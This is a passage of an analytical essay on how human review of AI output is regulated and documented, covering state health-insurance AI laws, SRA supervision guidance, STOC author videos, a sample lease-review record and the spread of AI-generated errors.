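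American states have concentrated on health insurance. Seven passed laws in 2026 on how insurers use AI in coverage decisions, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws all try to prevent an algorithm from making the final decision to refuse coverage, but small differences in their wording could determine whether a company like Cigna is allowed to have a doctor approve refusals in batches.

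Under Nebraska's law, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for a refusal on medical grounds, the American Medical Association (AMA) reports. An insurer could argue that a doctor's click is a second basis. Indiana's law is a little firmer. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* explains that a human must review the patient's medical record before an automated tool alone can reduce a claim to a cheaper billing code on medical grounds. The reviewer can be any employee or contractor, so the law doesn't ensure that they understand the record.

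Other states set standards for the reviewer's competence or for how the review is done. The Colorado General Assembly requires approval by a professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved". A retired paediatrician reviewing cancer treatment might not meet that standard. In Washington, reviewers must consider each patient's history and individual circumstances and the treating provider's recommendations, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Utah will require "independent medical judgment" from January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Arizona already requires independent medical judgment and an "individual review" by a licensed physician, according to Fox News.

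Arizona's wording would be the hardest to reconcile with fifty refusals in ten seconds. Arizona's rule also covers claims for treatment the patient has already had, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and Cigna's PxDx system handled claims of that kind. Utah's and Washington's rules concern requests for approval before treatment, so a system like PxDx could fall outside them. Texas instead bars automated systems from making a refusal even "partly".

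These laws may not change much by themselves. California already required a competent, licensed professional to make such refusals when Cigna allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each, and patients still had to sue to find out what the doctors had done. A law that requires judgement is hard to enforce unless someone can see evidence that the reviewer exercised it. Colorado's law partly addresses this by requiring insurers to explain how they keep enough audit information to show that they complied.

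### Getting the reasons written down

In June 2026 the SRA, the regulator of English solicitors, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* in response to a Court of Appeal ruling on what unqualified staff may do in litigation. The guidance covers AI only in a short passage, which says that AI-assisted work needs "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" (SRA, 2026).

The general parts of the guidance are more helpful. Solicitors must be able to justify their decisions, so the SRA expects them to record their reasons when they design systems and decide how to delegate work. That would apply to a firm's decision to allow ninety seconds for each lease summary. Firms should also consider how many people each supervisor can handle. If a supervisor looks only at a sample, the sample should include work that nobody asked her to check. One good practice that firms suggested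 is explaining tracked changes, so that a colleague can see why the supervisor altered the text.

The guidance creates no new duties and does not require a written reason for every approval, but the SRA takes it into account when deciding whether a solicitor broke the rules. In August the SRA followed up with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), telling solicitors that using AI does not "diminish or transfer" their responsibility. It had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing in the year to July 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

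The timing of a written reason matters as much as its content. The second letter in *Cork* gave many reasons, but a lawyer and an AI program composed them after the court had complained. A reason time-stamped before the approval is much better evidence. It is better still if the reviewer records a first judgement before she sees the AI system's answer, just as the radiologist in the double-reading experiment first read the scan on his own.

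A reviewer can easily record their own answer before seeing the AI's when reading a scan, because the answer is short. For a long document, they can instead list what it should contain, which helps them catch omissions, the hardest errors to spot in a fluent draft. For example, a property lawyer who lists "end date, right to leave early, repairs, rent reviews" before opening a lease report will notice if one is missing.

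STOC goes further and asks authors to explain their work aloud. AI can now produce papers that solve important open problems their authors don't understand, so an author may be unable to answer a basic question about a correct result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for every submission, covering the main results, the key ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. A listed author must give the talk and be visible in the video. AI may help with slides and editing but may not deliver the talk. The conference treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors don't upload a video.

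Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take nearly 700 hours in total (1,665 videos at 25 minutes each). They may consult one when they suspect that the authors do not understand their paper, and they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This could be unfair to a brilliant mathematician who speaks badly, although the organisers say that production quality does not count. The larger weakness is that nobody questions the speaker. An author could rehearse a script written by an AI system, and some will. But talking through a proof for 25 minutes takes more understanding than ticking a box, and a hesitant or garbled talk gives reviewers some evidence that the author does not understand the work.

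### A review record for one letter

A shop tenant wants to leave before the lease runs out, and a law firm has an AI system draft a letter of advice. According to the draft, the tenant can leave on 24 June 2027 after giving three months' notice, with no other conditions. The draft also cites *Mannai v Eagle Star* (1997), a real House of Lords decision, to support the claim that courts forgive small slips in such notices. Before opening the draft, the solicitor notes that the letter should cover the end date, the notice period, any conditions and where to send the notice. She then spends forty minutes on the review and about six more on this record, which she saves with the original draft and the prompts.

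| Point in the letter | Checked against | What she did, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Lease can end on 24 June 2027 | Signed lease, clause 8.1 | Left as drafted |
| Three months' notice | Clause 8.2 | Changed to six months, as the clause requires |
| No other conditions | Clause 8 and the 2021 amendment | Added that the tenant must have paid all rent by the end date |
| Courts forgive small slips | The judgment in *Mannai* | Deleted, because it might make the client careless about the notice |
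| Where to send the notice | Clause 14 | Added, because the draft left it out |
| Whether the tenant has paid its rent | Nothing | Left unchecked, because the client has the accounts. The letter asks the client to confirm |

The client confirms that it has paid and gives notice on time. The landlord then refuses to end the lease because the client owes £900 in service charges, which clause 1 defines as part of the "rent". The client has to pay for an empty shop for another five years and sues the solicitor.

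Two years after the review, a barrister asks her at trial whether she read the lease or just trusted the AI. She can point to her correction of the notice period, which she could not have made from the draft alone. He asks where she looked for conditions, and she can name the clause and the amendment. He asks why she never checked the client's payments. She can show that she decided not to, had a reason, and told the client so in the letter.

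Then he asks whether she looked up what "rent" meant. The record lists clause 8 but not clause 1, so she has no evidence that she did. She may well lose the case on that question. But the court has a decision to examine, the experts can argue about whether a competent property lawyer would have read the definition, and the client learns what went wrong. From an approval log alone, the barrister could have established only that she had the file open for forty-six minutes.

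Without the record, the lawyer would have struggled to answer the other three questions, and a judge might have inferred that she had checked nothing. Some lawyers will still conclude that they are safer without a record, since it is the best evidence against them, but that is true only for this one question.

### Better reviews, or better paperwork?

There is little evidence that any of these measures catches more errors. Florida's rule is six months old, several of the clinician laws have not taken effect, and STOC calls its policies experiments. Promises have a particularly poor record. A 2012 study reported that people fill out forms more honestly when they sign the declaration at the top instead of the bottom, but the effect failed to replicate and the journal retracted the paper in 2021.

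Recording a first judgement has somewhat better support, but most of the evidence concerns how a review looks to others. The double-reading experiment found that it reduces blame but did not show that it helps radiologists find more bleeds. The pathology experts who made their own estimates first still abandoned a correct answer about 7% of the time after seeing the AI advice, and the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

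Planting errors in AI output directly measures how often reviewers detect them. A firm that starts requiring written reasons for approvals can plant errors before and after the change and see whether reviewers catch more of them. If they catch 40% both times, the written reasons have not improved detection. No regulator seems to require this test, although it would give better evidence of whether the change worked than another policy document.

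AI can also write the reasons. Given the lease and the draft letter, a current AI system could fill in the solicitor's table convincingly in seconds, including a plausible item left unchecked. A peer review of a scientific paper consists almost entirely of reasons, and Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR were written entirely by AI.

A rule against using AI to prepare the record would be hard to enforce and might be a mistake, since an AI system could usefully list the clauses a reviewer should check. The firm needs to know whether the reviewer understood the decisions and made them herself. The most practical way to find out is for a colleague to pick one approval in fifty and, within a day or two, spend five minutes asking her why she accepted a particular statement. She would not know in advance which approval the colleague would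 pick, so she would have a reason to understand all of them. Unlike an author recording a STOC video, she could not read her answers from a script.

The table estimates how much time these practices add for a lease reviewer who already spends five minutes on each summary. The times are guesses, except that planting one error per hundred summaries adds one more summary to check.

| Measure | Extra seconds per summary | Summaries in an eight-hour day |
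|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96 |
| One planted error per hundred summaries | 3 | 95 |
| Five minutes of questions on one approval in fifty | 6 | 94 |
| A short written reason for each approval | 30 | 87 |
| A list of expected clauses before opening the draft | 60 | 80 |
| All four | 99 | 72 |

At $60 an hour, the four measures together cost $1.65 per summary in the reviewer's time. Unchecked errors cost clients an average of $10 per summary, and a five-minute check already prevents $8 of that. The measures would have to catch over four-fifths of the remaining errors to justify their cost on that basis alone, which is unlikely. But they may also stop the reviewer from slipping back to a ninety-second glance, which would let through another $6 of losses. If the firm pays for her five minutes either way, the measures are worth their cost once they prevent that lapse on about 28% of summaries.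 Planting errors and asking questions together cost only 15 cents per summary, so a firm that wanted to spend less at first would start with those.

Authors do most of the extra work for STOC's videos. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished talk for an earlier conference, when the videos were for the public. The new videos need no polish, but if each takes an author four hours, the 1,665 submissions will still take more than 6,600 hours of researchers' time, much of it on papers that nobody suspected.

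### Stopping errors from spreading

Every measure so far concerns a single piece of work and the person who approves it. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), argues that this misses the larger danger, which is that other people reuse the error. For example, a lawyer saves a brief with an invented case in the firm's files, a colleague copies the passage, and a court quotes it in an opinion, which gives the falsehood a respectable source. Professionals can usually trace and correct an ordinary mistake, but Haber thinks that AI errors often go uncorrected because they are polished and numerous.

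Under Florida's rule, a lawyer can truthfully represent that a court opinion exists and that she has cited it accurately, even if the opinion repeats an invented principle.

Haber wants rules that interrupt the spread of errors at five stages: prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience. Prevention aims to stop AI systems from producing flawed output, and containment aims to intercept that output before anyone adopts it. Control manages how professionals incorporate AI output into their work. Mitigation corrects decisions based on false information, and resilience prepares institutions for new kinds of error. Haber offers these as principles that different professions can adapt.

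Haber overstates some of the argument. The article says that professional liability rules presume intentional misconduct, but negligence law does not. It also claims, citing a May 2025 newspaper report, that errors become more frequent as models improve, but models that search for sources now invent fewer references. The case for stopping errors from spreading does not depend on their becoming more frequent. A subtle misreading of a real source probably spreads further than an invented case, because anyone who looks up the citation will find that the source exists.

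About one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, according to research Naito cites. The SRA gives a fictional example of a similar failure that does not involve AI. A firm uses a template to advise clients on new leases, the developer changes its standard terms, and the paralegals do not realise that they need to read the leases too. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five years and pays a £15,000 fine. An AI system using the same template would repeat the mistake faster.

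Sharing corrections can matter more than improving each review. Suppose a template contains a mistake, lawyers use it for 200 letters, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing. If each lawyer who notices fixes only her own letter, 160 wrong letters go out. If the first to notice reports it and the firm corrects the template, an average of only four go out before that happens. The firm can then find those four clients and warn them, provided that its review records show which letters used the template. (This assumes that the reviewers' chances are independent. If they all share the same blind spot, nobody reports anything.)

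For this to work, people have to report mistakes, including their own, but the threat of punishment discourages them. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA get limited protection from penalties. Lawyers have no close equivalent, although the judge in *Cork* suggested that an honest answer and an apology might have ended the matter. A similar scheme for AI errors could protect a solicitor who reports a bad template before anyone complains, while still letting clients sue for their losses. It should not protect anyone who gives a court an untrue explanation, as Lawyer A's firm did in its second letter.
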